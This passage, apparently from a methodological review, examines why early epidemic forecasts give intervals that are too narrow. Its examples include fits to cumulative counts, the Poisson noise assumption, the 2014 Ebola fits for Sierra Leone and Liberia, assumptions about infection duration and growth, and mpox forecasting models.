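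A correct 99 per cent interval extends 2.58 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, an interval that contains the truth a quarter of the time extends only 0.32 standard errors. The stated standard error must then have been about eight times too small, compared with between six and seven times in the earlier example with constant incidence.

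The 25 per cent figure depends on the design of the experiment, including the length of the series. Extending the running total in the constant-incidence example from 12 weeks to 39 makes the stated standard error about 12 times too small and reduces the coverage of a 95 per cent interval from about a quarter to about an eighth.

King and colleagues refitted the same 1,500 simulated series using ordinary least squares. The intervals from running totals were again too narrow, with coverage far below 99 per cent, so the negative binomial observation model had not caused the low coverage.

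This is strong evidence against fitting to running totals, but weaker evidence for the alternative that King and colleagues recommend. Their simulation study fitted only deterministic models, so it did not measure the coverage of a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts. The simulations by Li, Dushoff and Bolker, described above, provide some of the missing evidence.

### Why better reporting can make intervals worse

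Many early projections use something simpler than an SEIR model. A modeller can fit a curve with roughly the right shape and read the growth rate $r$ from it, without describing transmission at all. Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates*, compared four such curves. With $x$ for new cases, $c$ for cumulative cases and $K$ for the final size of the epidemic, they are:

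- Exponential: $x(t) = x_0e^{rt}$, which never slows down.
- Logistic: $c' = rc\,(1 - c/K)$, which slows as the total approaches $K$.
- Richards: $c' = rc\,[1 - (c/K)^a]$, where $a$ controls how abruptly the slowdown comes.
- Delayed logistic: deaths follow a logistic curve of cases after a random delay.

They generated 1,000 outbreaks from a stochastic SEIR model with a population of one million and parameters resembling those of the 1918 influenza pandemic. $R_0$ was 2 and the true growth rate was 0.12 per day, so cases doubled about every six days. From each outbreak they took three daily series: all cases, a 2 per cent sample of cases, and deaths. In the model, 2 per cent of infected people died, after an average of 30 days. They fitted the curves by maximum likelihood, assuming Poisson noise.

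When every case was in the reports, the 95 per cent intervals had poor coverage for all four curves. The estimates themselves centred on the true growth rate, so the intervals were too narrow rather than in the wrong place. Coverage was much better for the two thinner series, at least when the data ran up to about the peak of the epidemic:

| Daily data | Richards | Delayed logistic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
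| 2 per cent of cases | Very close to 95% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Deaths | 88% | 84% | Much lower |

Discarding 98 per cent of the cases improves the interval by making it wider. The relative size of Poisson noise shrinks with the square root of the count. Complete reporting multiplies the counts by 50, so the fitting method produces an interval about seven times narrower. Chance variation in the first few chains of transmission is the same in both series, but a deterministic curve makes no allowance for it. When only 2 per cent of cases are reported, the counting noise is large enough to cover this variation too, more or less by accident.

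Better surveillance can therefore make a deterministic model's intervals less trustworthy, even though it makes the estimates more precise. The good figures in the table also come from data that extend to the epidemic's peak, when it is too late for early projections.

Ma and colleagues advise against the exponential curve altogether. Its intervals were extremely narrow, and its estimates fell below the true rate as soon as the number of susceptible people began to fall. A modeller can avoid this underestimation by using only the first part of the series, but that leaves few data points, and there is no good rule for where to stop. The estimates were similar with daily and weekly data, which is reassuring because many health agencies publish only weekly counts.

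They also fitted the curves directly to cumulative deaths. Coverage was much lower than with daily deaths for every curve, so the problem with fitting cumulative counts extends beyond SEIR models and the settings King and colleagues chose.

I think an interval for the underlying growth rate matters for projections, because the chance events that sped up or slowed an outbreak's early growth won't persist. Ma and colleagues accept that the interval hardly matters to someone who only wants to describe a particular epidemic, as long as the curve fits that outbreak well.

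If an outbreak grows faster than its underlying rate in the first month by chance, its expected growth in the second month returns to that rate, so a projection that extends the first month's growth will be too high.

Ma and colleagues doubted that methods for separating process noise from measurement error could help in a single outbreak, because these methods need so much data. Less than two years later, King and colleagues took the opposite view after fitting a stochastic model to weekly Ebola reports from three countries.

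### Weekly or daily counts with too little noise

In the simulations by Ma and colleagues, the Poisson distribution was a good description of the reporting noise. Real reports usually scatter more. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* measures the consequences in simulated outbreaks where everything except the noise assumption is correct. If the variance of the counts is $\phi$ times their mean, an interval with a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$ has an actual coverage of

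$$1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)}{\sqrt{\phi}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For a 90 per cent interval, the formula gives 82 per cent when $\phi$ is 1.5 and 50 per cent when $\phi$ is 6.

The simulations matched both figures. Four scenarios, each with 1,000 outbreaks, combined a constant reproductive number of 1.5 or 2.5 with one of these two noise levels. After a 14-day run-in, the Poisson method estimated the reproductive number from the next one or two weeks of daily counts. When the true value was 1.5, its 90 per cent intervals contained it 82 per cent of the time at the lower noise level and 50 per cent at the higher one. In the earlier example of a weekly count with a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,100, $\phi$ is 21, and the formula gives a 95 per cent interval coverage of only a third.

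Three methods that estimate the extra variance from the data brought coverage close to the nominal level. Assuming the wrong relationship between variance and mean made little difference. Coverage still fell slightly short at the higher noise level, more so with one week of data than with two. This is probably because seven counts are too few to estimate the noise well, a problem that also arises early in an outbreak.

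A health ministry usually wants a prediction interval rather than a confidence interval. *Accounting for Overdispersion Improves Prediction Interval Coverage in Early Outbreak Models* (Cedar News, 2026) describes a comparison of prediction intervals from least squares, Poisson regression and negative binomial regression. The researchers combined each method with an exponential curve for early growth and with a Gompertz curve, which levels off, for the later stage. According to the headline, allowing for overdispersion improved the coverage of the prediction intervals. The news item gives no coverage figures, but simple cases show how large the effect can be.

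In the earlier example of a week with an expected 100 reports and a variance of 2,100, a Poisson model gives a 95 per cent prediction interval of about 80 to 120 cases. Only about a third of actual counts will fall inside that interval, even if the expected number is right.

Least squares has a different weakness, because it assumes that errors have the same typical size throughout. Suppose an outbreak doubles every five weeks and reports scatter by a fixed percentage of their mean. After eight weeks, least squares estimates an average error from all the counts, small and large. Four weeks later, the true scatter is about 2.6 times that estimate, so a 95 per cent interval based on it contains the count only about 55 per cent of the time, even though the curve is again exactly right.

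### Bayesian and frequentist fitting

The method for turning a fit into an interval also matters. A frequentist modeller typically refits the model to artificial data sets, as in the forecasts for Guangdong and Zhejiang. A Bayesian modeller starts with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and reweights it by the likelihood. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using the same deterministic model and error assumption.

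Their first simulated outbreak came from a deterministic SEIR model with an $R_0$ of 2, a population of 100,000 and half of all cases reported. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of five cases a day. This was a very easy test because the noise was tiny beside a peak of roughly 1,500 reported cases a day, the data contained no process noise, and both methods fitted the model that had generated the data.

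Karami and colleagues fitted the first 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 days of data and forecast the next 10 and 30 days. With 50 days of data, every method forecast poorly 30 days ahead, but the Bayesian 95 per cent prediction intervals contained all the later counts. With 60 days, just before the peak, all the methods predicted the peak correctly. With 70 days, just after the peak, the frequentist intervals contained none of the counts in the 10-day forecast and 30 per cent of those in the 30-day forecast, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them.

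One of the two Bayesian versions used flat priors over the same ranges that the frequentist method searched, so prior knowledge does not explain the difference. The frequentist estimates at day 70 were noticeably biased, and in such clean data that is enough to put a narrow band in the wrong place. According to the paper's description, the frequentist band also came from the refitted curves alone, without new reporting noise, which makes it too narrow for daily counts even when the curve is right.

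These percentages measure something different from the 25 per cent in the study by King and colleagues. Karami and colleagues simulated one series for each value of $R_0$ and counted the days on which the interval contained the reported number. A single misplaced curve can miss ten days in a row, so 0 per cent shows only that one forecast failed badly. Full coverage is equally weak evidence that the Bayesian intervals were too wide, because perfectly calibrated 95 per cent intervals would contain all of ten counts about 60 per cent of the time if the noise were independent.

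The study also included a simulated outbreak with an $R_0$ of 1.5 and four real ones: the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and in Cumberland, Maryland, plague in Bombay in 1896–97, and COVID-19 in Switzerland. The Bayesian methods, especially with flat priors, tended to forecast better early in an epidemic, while the frequentist method did well after the peak of the real outbreaks. The frequentist method often had the smaller average error, but its intervals were less reliable. The Bayesian advantage in early projections applies only to the comparison with this particular frequentist procedure.

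### When the simulator and the model agree

All these experiments test the fitted model under easier conditions than a real outbreak. In the study by King and colleagues, $R_0$ and the reporting probability stayed constant for 39 weeks, everyone mixed with everyone, and the modellers knew how long people were infectious. In West Africa, people changed their behaviour and the disease moved between local hotspots. An interval that fails in simulation is therefore unlikely to do better in a real outbreak, and good performance in simulation does not guarantee that it will be reliable there.

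In some of the tests, the fitted model differed from the process that generated the data. Ma and colleagues fitted simple curves to outbreaks simulated with an SEIR model. The work on Poisson assumptions included data from a branching process with superspreading, and the pattern of results was the same. Both mismatches are mild, because the curves have nearly the right shape and the branching process keeps the same average growth from one generation to the next.

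Researchers can make the test harder by simulating from a more complicated model than the one they fit. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Funk, 2026) did this with simulated sexual networks. But a simulation includes only the complications its designers thought of, and real forecasts face others as well. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson, 2024) found that coverage of 95 per cent prediction intervals fell below 50 per cent while cases were rising in three major waves.

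## The Sierra Leone Ebola data fitted four ways

In the second half of their paper, King and colleagues turned from simulated outbreaks to the West African Ebola epidemic as of the start of October 2014. Although they could not measure coverage there, they could vary either the model or the data while holding the other fixed and see how much the projection changed. They could also check whether outbreaks simulated from the fitted model looked like the real one.

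### The reports and the fits

The data came from a chart in WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014), which showed weekly confirmed and probable cases up to 28 September. King and colleagues digitized the chart, so their series contains fractional counts such as 5.494 cases. WHO warned in the same report that Ebola cases were under-reported.

The three countries' series look very different:

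- Sierra Leone has 17 weeks of data. Reports rose fairly steadily from 57 in the second week to 300 in the last, and add up to 2,085.
- Liberia has 18 weeks. Reports reached 410 a week in mid-September, then fell to 301 and 240.
- Guinea has 39 weeks. Reports kept rising and falling, and once went from 5 a week to 92 within three weeks.

King and colleagues also added the countries together to make a regional series, so that they could compare their results with earlier regional forecasts.

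King and colleagues used the same SEIR model as before, with the durations fixed at 11.4 and 7 days, and estimated $R_0$, the reporting overdispersion $k$ and the number of people infected at the start. They had also hoped to estimate the reporting probability $\rho$, but every value fitted equally well, because halving $\rho$ and doubling the initial number of infections leaves the expected reports unchanged. The data could have distinguished between values of $\rho$ only if susceptible people had become scarce. Even if clinics reported only one case in five, Sierra Leone's 2,085 reports represented about 10,400 infections in a population of 6.2 million. King and colleagues therefore fixed $\rho$ at 0.2.

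They fitted both models by maximum likelihood. For the stochastic model, they used iterated filtering, a variant of the particle filter in which each particle has its own slightly altered parameter values. The filter keeps the particles that match the reports, along with their parameter values. The method repeats this (here 60 times, with 2,000 particles), making the alterations smaller on each pass, until the remaining values settle near the maximum of the likelihood.

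### A thin envelope and a wide one

The paper's main forecast figure shows Sierra Leone's weekly cases projected 13 weeks ahead, to late December 2014, with two 95 per cent simulation envelopes. The deterministic model fitted to running totals gives a thin envelope, while the stochastic model fitted to weekly counts gives a much wider one that widens further with the forecast horizon.

King and colleagues built the two envelopes differently. For the thin one, they drew 3,000 sets of parameter values from the region of high likelihood, calculated one curve for each set, and added reporting noise to each curve 20 times. For the wide one, they drew 200 sets and ran a particle filter with 2,000 particles on each, up to the last report. They then simulated every particle forward at random from its state at that point, which gave 400,000 possible futures. In both cases, they gave more weight to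 parameter values that explained the data better.

King and colleagues attribute the difference in width to correlated errors in the totals, underestimated reporting noise and missing process noise. But the figure changes both the model and the data at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### Separating the model from the data

For that, the paper's appendix fits both models to both kinds of data. King and colleagues included the stochastic fit to running totals only for comparison, and say that nobody would do it in practice. The results for Liberia and Sierra Leone, with 95 per cent intervals for $R_0$, are:

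| Model and data | Liberia, $R_0$ | Sierra Leone, $R_0$ | Sierra Leone, $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, weekly counts | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 0.038 |
| Deterministic, weekly counts | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) | 0.04 |
| Stochastic, running totals | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 1.3 (1.2–1.3) | 0.0005 |
| Deterministic, running totals | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) | 0.0011 |

All four fits for Sierra Leone give an $R_0$ of 1.3, which corresponds to cases doubling roughly every six weeks. The reports rose from 57 to 300 at about that pace.

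The effect on the intervals is clearest for Liberia. Changing from weekly counts to running totals reduces the interval's width from 0.5 to 0.2, while changing the model makes no visible difference. Over 13 weeks of unchecked growth, projections from the two ends of the interval would differ by a factor of about 4.6 for the wider interval and 1.8 for the narrower one. The Sierra Leone intervals suggest a similar pattern, but they are so narrow that rounding to one decimal place hides much of the detail.

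The choice of data has an even larger effect on $k$. For Sierra Leone, the estimate falls from about 0.04 on weekly counts to 0.001 or less on running totals. The formula given earlier for the noise in a growing running total predicts a fall to about 0.002. The estimates are probably lower than that because the fitted curve absorbs some of the remaining error. The stochastic model gives the lowest value, perhaps because random transmission lets it follow small bumps in the totals, leaving less variation to attribute to reporting noise.

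The drop in $k$ narrows the spread of the projected reports. If the expected number of reports in a week is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 200 when $k$ is 0.04 and about 46 when $k$ is 0.0011. Reporting noise alone would then give a band of roughly 600 to 1,400 with the larger $k$ and 910 to 1,090 with the smaller.

### How much each choice widens the band

The appendix plots the Sierra Leone envelopes for all four combinations but does not list their values. A rough calculation from the fitted parameters gives an idea of what they contain. The table shows the standard deviation of a single week's reports 13 weeks ahead, as a share of the projected number:

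| Model and data | From $R_0$ | From reporting noise | From chance in later transmission | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, weekly counts | 21% | 20% | 4% | 29% |
| Deterministic, weekly counts | 10% | 20% | none | 22% |
| Stochastic, running totals | 11% | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Deterministic, running totals | 6% | 4% | none | 8% |

The calculation leaves out uncertainty about how many people were infected at the end of September. The $R_0$ column is the least reliable because it relies on the rounded intervals. The difference between 21 and 10 per cent could be partly due to rounding, especially as Liberia's intervals are the same for both models.

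Even so, the choice of data affects the width of the band more than the choice of model does. Fitting weekly counts instead of running totals makes the band two to three times as wide with either model, while switching from the deterministic to the stochastic model widens it by roughly a third to a half.

The small contribution from later transmission is surprising, because King and colleagues attribute the growth of the wide envelope to process noise. With 300 reports a week and a reporting probability of 0.2, about 1,500 people were becoming infectious every week. The only process noise in their model comes from chance events affecting individuals, which largely average out among that many people. The spread from this noise grows from about 1 per cent after one week to 4 per cent after 13, but the spread from uncertainty about $R_0$ grows much faster. Most of the widening would therefore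 also appear in a deterministic projection, provided that the modeller had fitted it to weekly counts and used an interval for $R_0$ wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

The model leaves out shared shocks, such as a nationwide change in burial practices, which would have mattered even in an outbreak of this size. Shocks of 10 per cent per generation, as in the earlier example, would raise the stochastic model's combined figure from 29 to about 37 per cent over 13 weeks, or about five generations of Ebola.

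The width also depends on the assumed reporting probability, $\rho$. King and colleagues note that fixing $\rho$ does not affect how well the model fits. But it does determine how many infections the reports represent, and so how much chance variation averages out. If clinics had reported every case, there would have been only 300 new infections a week, and the 4 per cent would have been about 8 per cent. The data cannot determine $\rho$, so they cannot determine this part of the width either.

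### Checking the model against the outbreak

A model with the right growth rate can still describe an outbreak poorly. If the model is good, the real data should look like one of its simulated outbreaks. Modellers can test this by calculating a statistic for the real data and for many simulations, then checking whether the real value is unusual among the simulated ones.

King and colleagues noticed that their simulated outbreaks were more jagged from week to week than the real ones. They measured this with the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each week's case count and the previous week's, which is lower for more jagged series. They simulated 500 outbreaks from each fitted stochastic model and compared the results with the data.

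For Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the real autocorrelation was higher than in almost all the simulations, so the model failed the check. For Sierra Leone, the real value was not unusual.

When cases in Guinea rose above the trend, they tended to stay above it for a while. The fitted model instead treats most departures from the trend as reporting errors, drawn afresh each week. With Guinea's $k$ of 0.37, the standard deviation of these errors is about 60 per cent of the expected count, so simulated reports vary much more from week to week than the real ones did.

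King and colleagues suggest that geography explains the failed check. Maps of four consecutive days of cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone show hotspots flaring up and fading in different places, whereas the SEIR model assumes that everyone in a country mixes with everyone else. A local flare-up lasts for several weeks, which would produce the smoother pattern in the data. If this explanation is right, the failed check also suggests that restricting movement and coordinating control measures between districts might help. *Multi-population stochastic modeling of Ebola in Sierra Leone* later examined this question using a stochastic model of differences between Sierra Leone's districts.

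The regional series has an additional problem. Its $R_0$ of 1.5 lies between Guinea's 1.2 and Liberia's 1.9, and doesn't describe either country well.

The result of the check can depend on how the modeller measures smoothness. King, Ionides and He (2026), in *Case Study*, repeated the check for Guinea using the logarithm of the case counts, which gives less weight to the largest weeks. The autocorrelation was 0.76 in the data and 0.61 in the average simulation. About 8 per cent of the simulations had a higher value than the data, so this is only weak evidence of a problem. The scatter around the trend had looked too large in plots of the simulations, but it was almost exactly the same as in the data.

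Sierra Leone's good result is also less reassuring than it seems. King, Ionides and He (2025), in *Exercises*, compared the data's growth rate, scatter, autocorrelation, largest weekly count and total number of cases with those of 500 simulations, and found none of the real values unusual. But the fitting method had already chosen parameters to match the outbreak's growth and size, so the model was unlikely to fail on those measures. Autocorrelation is a weak test for a similar reason. Consecutive weeks in a steadily growing outbreak resemble each other because they lie on the same rising curve, which any model with the right growth rate will reproduce.

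The 2015 paper therefore includes harder checks. One removes the exponential trend and then calculates the autocorrelation of what remains at lags of one, two and three weeks. This tests only the departures from the curve, where a wrong model is more likely to be detected. On these checks, King and colleagues found it less plausible that the Sierra Leone data had come from their model.

### Why a stochastic fit makes failures easier to see

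A deterministic fit treats every gap between the curve and the data as measurement error. A month of weekly case counts above the curve therefore counts as four separate chance errors and only increases the estimate of the noise. The fit itself does not reveal this problem, but a modeller can find it by plotting the errors in order.

In a stochastic model, such a month can also arise because a few extra infections early on led to more later. Fitting the model therefore divides the departures from the trend between transmission and reporting, and each simulation from the fitted model is an alternative outbreak with both kinds of variation. If these outbreaks still don't resemble the real one, the mismatch can't be due to leaving out chance, and the modeller has to question something else, such as the assumption about mixing.

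This check doesn't require a stochastic model, because a modeller can also simulate reports from a deterministic model with an observation model and calculate their autocorrelation. With Guinea's weekly counts, both models gave a $k$ of 0.37, so reports simulated from the deterministic model would probably have looked too jagged as well.

This kind of check is nearly useless on running totals. In Sierra Leone's cumulative series, the correlation between one week's total and the next is above 0.99, as it would be for almost any growing outbreak. This smoothness makes the fit look good and removes the evidence that the model is wrong.

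### A wide envelope can still be wrong

King and colleagues state that they do not consider the SEIR model adequate for accurate forecasts of this epidemic. They kept it simple because early modellers often use such models and because they wanted to isolate the statistical choices. Their comparison shows that one envelope is too thin for the model behind it. They did not measure the other envelope's coverage, so the comparison does not establish that its width is right.

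All four fits understate the uncertainty in $R_0$ because they fix the average infectious period at 7 days. If it were 10 days, the same growth rate would imply an $R_0$ of about 1.38 instead of 1.32. That difference is almost as large as the full width of the $R_0$ interval from the deterministic model fitted to running totals. The projection would change less, because the data determine the growth rate more directly than $R_0$.

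The failed checks affect the projection more seriously. In the stochastic model, reporting noise is independent from week to week, so it mostly cancels in a total over several weeks. A standard deviation of 20 per cent in each week becomes about 6 per cent for the 13-week total. If the real departures from the model last for weeks, as they seem to have done in Guinea and Liberia, they cancel much less. An official planning for the total number of patients could then get a band that is too narrow, even if the band for each week looks wide.

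Later case counts allow only a rough test of the projections, because the paper does not list the values of its envelopes. Starting from 300 reports a week, an $R_0$ of 1.32 leads to about 1,250 a week by the end of December, and an $R_0$ of 1.2, the bottom of the wider interval, leads to about 750. The actual numbers were much lower. Statens Serum Institut (2014), Denmark's infectious disease institute, reported 397 new confirmed cases in Sierra Leone for the first week of December. *Ebola Virus* (2014), an update dated 29 December from the French public health agency, Santé publique France, gave 315. WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2015) gave 248 for the week to 4 January.

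These later figures include only confirmed cases, but the fitted series also included probable ones. That difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because WHO's totals for Sierra Leone at the start of January included 7,602 confirmed cases and only 287 probable ones. The thin envelope was almost certainly too high. The wide one very probably was too, unless it extended far below the range that its $R_0$ interval implies.

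A forecast for Liberia would have missed by much more. King and colleagues did not publish one, but with an $R_0$ of 1.7, the bottom of the wider interval, weekly reports there would have grown from 240 to about 4,000 by the end of December. WHO counted 8 confirmed and 40 probable cases in Liberia in the five days to 2 January. Reports had already been falling for two weeks when the data ended, and a model with a constant $R_0$ well above 1 and plenty of susceptible people cannot project a continued fall.

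These misses are weak evidence about which statistical method was better, because both methods assumed that transmission would continue unchanged while the international response was expanding. In the University of Michigan's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015), King argued that early forecasts, including the one by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were wrong partly because of inappropriate methods and not only because the intervention succeeded. The four Sierra Leone fits don't support that explanation of the overshoot. They all give an $R_0$ of 1.3 and therefore nearly the same central line, so a better method would have made the forecast less confident but hardly any lower.

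A model fitted to weekly counts can still give a poor central projection. Atlas of Science's *Modeling epidemics and analyzing Ebola incidence data using Numerus Model Builder* describes another deterministic model of the same outbreak, fitted to new cases rather than running totals. With only the first ten weeks of data, it would have greatly overestimated the epidemic's severity.

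## Different model structures fitted to the same early data

The four Sierra Leone fits gave nearly the same central projection because they all used the same SEIR equations. A model with different equations can match the early reports just as well and give a very different projection. The interval around each projection doesn't account for the possibility that the other model is right.

Early case reports provide little information about how much the length of infection varies from person to person, whether growth is truly exponential, or what will eventually slow the epidemic, so every model has to make assumptions about all three.

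### How long infections last

In the simplest SEIR model, people leave the exposed and infectious groups at a constant rate, however long they have been there. If the average infectious period is 7 days, 13 per cent of people stop being infectious within a day, and about as many are still infectious after two weeks. Most real infections vary less in duration. Modellers can reproduce this by splitting the exposed group into $m$ consecutive stages and the infectious group into $n$. The average time in each group stays the same, but individual times vary less as the number of stages increases.

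Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, examined how this choice affects the estimate of $R_0$. If cases grow at a rate $r$, then in the notation used earlier

$$R_0 = \frac{r\left(1 + \dfrac{r}{\alpha m}\right)^m}{\gamma\left[1 - \left(1 + \dfrac{r}{\gamma n}\right)^{-n}\right]}$$

This reduces to Ma's formula above when there is one stage of each kind. Wearing and colleagues credit the relationship to Anderson and Watson, and note that Lloyd had applied it to viruses multiplying inside the body.

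One of their examples is an infection that grows at a rate of 100 per year, so that cases double every two and a half days. The latent period (the time in the exposed group) and the infectious period both average one week. The formula gives:

| Assumption | $R_0$ | Reproduction number after a 90% cut in transmission |
|---|---|---|
| No latent period, variable infectious period | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Both periods variable (one stage each) | 8.5 | 0.9 |
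| Both periods the same for everyone | 15.3 | 1.5 |

All three models describe the same early growth and give the same projection for the next few weeks if nothing changes. But if the government then cuts transmission by 90 per cent, the outbreak shrinks in the first two models and keeps growing in the third.

The choice of duration distribution hardly matters for a slow epidemic. With the Ebola durations and a growth rate of 0.14 per week, $R_0$ is 1.40 with one exposed and one infectious stage, 1.42 with the three exposed stages that King and colleagues used, and 1.35 if everyone has the same durations. According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, assuming the variable durations always underestimates $R_0$, but the body of the paper limits this claim to fast-growing infections. In the Ebola example, the assumption overestimates $R_0$.

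Wearing and colleagues also fitted two models to daily data from an influenza outbreak in an English boarding school with 763 people at risk. The models produced similar curves, but the one without a latent period gave an $R_0$ of 3.74, while an SEIR model with two latent and two infectious stages gave 35.9. They attribute the size of the gap partly to the small population. The simpler model gave the same estimate from the first six data points as from longer series, while the SEIR estimate changed a lot as they added data. Influenza is known to have a latent period of one to four days, so the simpler model was less realistic, even though a modeller might reasonably have trusted its steadier estimate.

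The assumed durations also affect how well isolation appears to work. In a model with highly variable infectious periods, a few people stay infectious for a very long time, and isolating them prevents many infections. In reality, fewer people stay infectious that long, so the model overstates how effective isolation is. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (2007) notes more generally that several equations link the growth rate to the reproduction number, and that it is unclear which one applies to a new infection.

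### Exponential or slower growth

The models in the last table all grow exponentially at first. The generalized-growth model drops that assumption. If $C$ is the total number of cases so far,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC^p, \qquad C(t) = \left[r(1-p)t + C(0)^{1-p}\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

where the solution holds for $p$ below 1. When $p$ is 1, growth is exponential, and when $p$ is 0, the number of new cases stays constant. In between, each case adds fewer new ones as the total rises, perhaps because people infect the same few contacts or because they become more careful. The equation doesn't specify the cause.

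Suppose an outbreak has 10 cases at the start and 40 after four weeks. An exponential curve with $r = 0.347$ per week passes through both points, and so does a curve with $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.633$. The new cases each week are:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 47 | 187 |
| $p = 0.8$ | 4.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 26 | 54 |

In the first four weeks the curves never differ by more than one case a week, a difference no surveillance system could detect, but in week 12 they differ by a factor of 3.5.

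With so little data, the exponential model's interval would contain the slower curve. Thirty new cases determine the growth rate so poorly that a 95 per cent interval for week 12 runs from about 9 cases to about 4,000, even with only Poisson noise. But the interval narrows as reports accumulate, whether or not the growth is exponential.

Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, demonstrated the problem with simulated outbreaks in which growth was nearly exponential ($p$ between 0.9 and 0.96). They ran 500 simulations, each starting from a single case, with a new generation of cases every five days. They then fitted an exponential curve to the first three, four or five generations. With more generations, the estimated growth rate became more biased, whereas the generalized-growth model, which had produced the data, gave estimates that were centred on the true value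 and became more precise.

They also fitted both models to three generations and forecast the next three. The exponential forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks, even with $p$ at 0.96. In a rough calculation with their parameters, an exponential curve that starts from the same case and matches the new cases on day 15 reaches about 40,000 total cases by day 30, while the average outbreak reaches about 18,000. The exponential curve's poor fit was easier to see in longer series, so a modeller who checked would eventually notice it, though perhaps too late for the first projections.

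Estimates of $p$ for real outbreaks vary widely and are very uncertain. Chowell and Viboud report values above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay. Estimates for districts in the West African Ebola epidemic averaged about 0.6, but were close to 1 in Bo and near 0.1 in Kenema, both in Sierra Leone. National case totals can appear to grow exponentially even when growth in each district is slower, as long as the disease keeps reaching new districts.

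Modellers can fit the equation to new cases even though it contains the running total. Chowell and Viboud fitted its slope, $dC/dt$, to new cases, and *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial for forecasting software, also treats the slope as the incidence curve. With weekly reports, a modeller can compare each count with $C(t) - C(t-1)$. Here $C$ is the model's own total, so an error in one week's report does not carry over into the next.

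### Caution or immunity

Growth may slow because people become more careful, or because the people with the most contacts catch the infection first and are then immune. The second effect can be strong. Suppose that a tenth of the population has ten times as many contacts as everyone else, and that people mix in proportion to their contacts. By the time half of this group has been infected, so has about 11 per cent of the whole population, and the reproduction number has fallen by 46 per cent. In a model that gives everyone the same number of contacts, the same total number of infections would lower the reproduction number by only 11 per cent.

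Modellers have used both behaviour change and immunity to explain the 2022 outbreaks of mpox, a viral infection that spread mainly among men who have sex with men. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* (Brand, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2023) considers that changes in behaviour may have reduced transmission in the United Kingdom. The model in *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* assumes that men who recovered were immune and kept the same sexual behaviour. The difference matters for planning because cases can rise again when people relax their precautions, whereas immunity lasts longer.

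In October 2026, Green, Overton and colleagues used the simulated sexual networks mentioned earlier to test how much such assumptions affect forecasts. They compared five models. The simplest extrapolates recent cases with a random walk. The other four are renewal models, which calculate new infections by multiplying a weighted sum of past infections by the current reproduction number, $R_t$. These four differ in how they assume $R_t$ will change.

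The simulated outbreaks ran on 160 contact networks. In 30, everyone had the same number of partners. In another 30, a few people had very many. The last 100 also had features such as recurrent partners and a tendency to choose partners nearby. The test also included mpox data from London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Each model made forecasts at ten points in each outbreak, and the score measures how far the whole forecast distribution for days 22 to 28 lay from the actual number of cases. Lower is better, and these are the average scores on a logarithmic scale:

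| Model | Equal contacts | Unequal contacts | Realistic networks | Five cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk in cases | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.70 |
| $R_t$ moves at random | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.89–1.57 |
| $R_t$ moves at random and drifts down | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30–0.61 |
| $R_t$ falls as more people are infected | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.36–1.05 |
| $R_t$ falls along an S-shaped curve over time | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23–0.37 |

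Scores are comparable only within a column, because the networks differ in size. The model in which $R_t$ moves at random scored best by far when everyone had the same number of contacts, but worst in all five cities, where it kept projecting growth as the epidemics approached their peaks. The S-shaped curve scored best in every city except Madrid, where the model with a downward drift scored better.

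The S-shaped curve was designed to represent the early infection of well-connected people. But it depends only on time, so it would fit a decline caused by vaccination or caution just as well, as Green and colleagues acknowledge. Its success in the cities therefore doesn't show what caused the decline there. The model that links $R_t$ directly to the share of people infected did well on the realistic networks, where immunity was the only cause of the decline, but poorly in four of the five cities. Something besides immunity may have been slowing transmission in those four, but Green and colleagues suggest instead that early reports were too noisy to estimate how fast $R_t$ falls as infections accumulate.

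Even the amount of immunity can be unclear. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) reports several COVID-19 scenarios that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people.

### Putting behaviour into the model

A modeller who expects people's caution to slow the epidemic can include that effect in the equations. Park, Kim and Lee (2021) let transmission respond to the course of the epidemic in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*. A relatively small response delayed the peak by up to 50 per cent.

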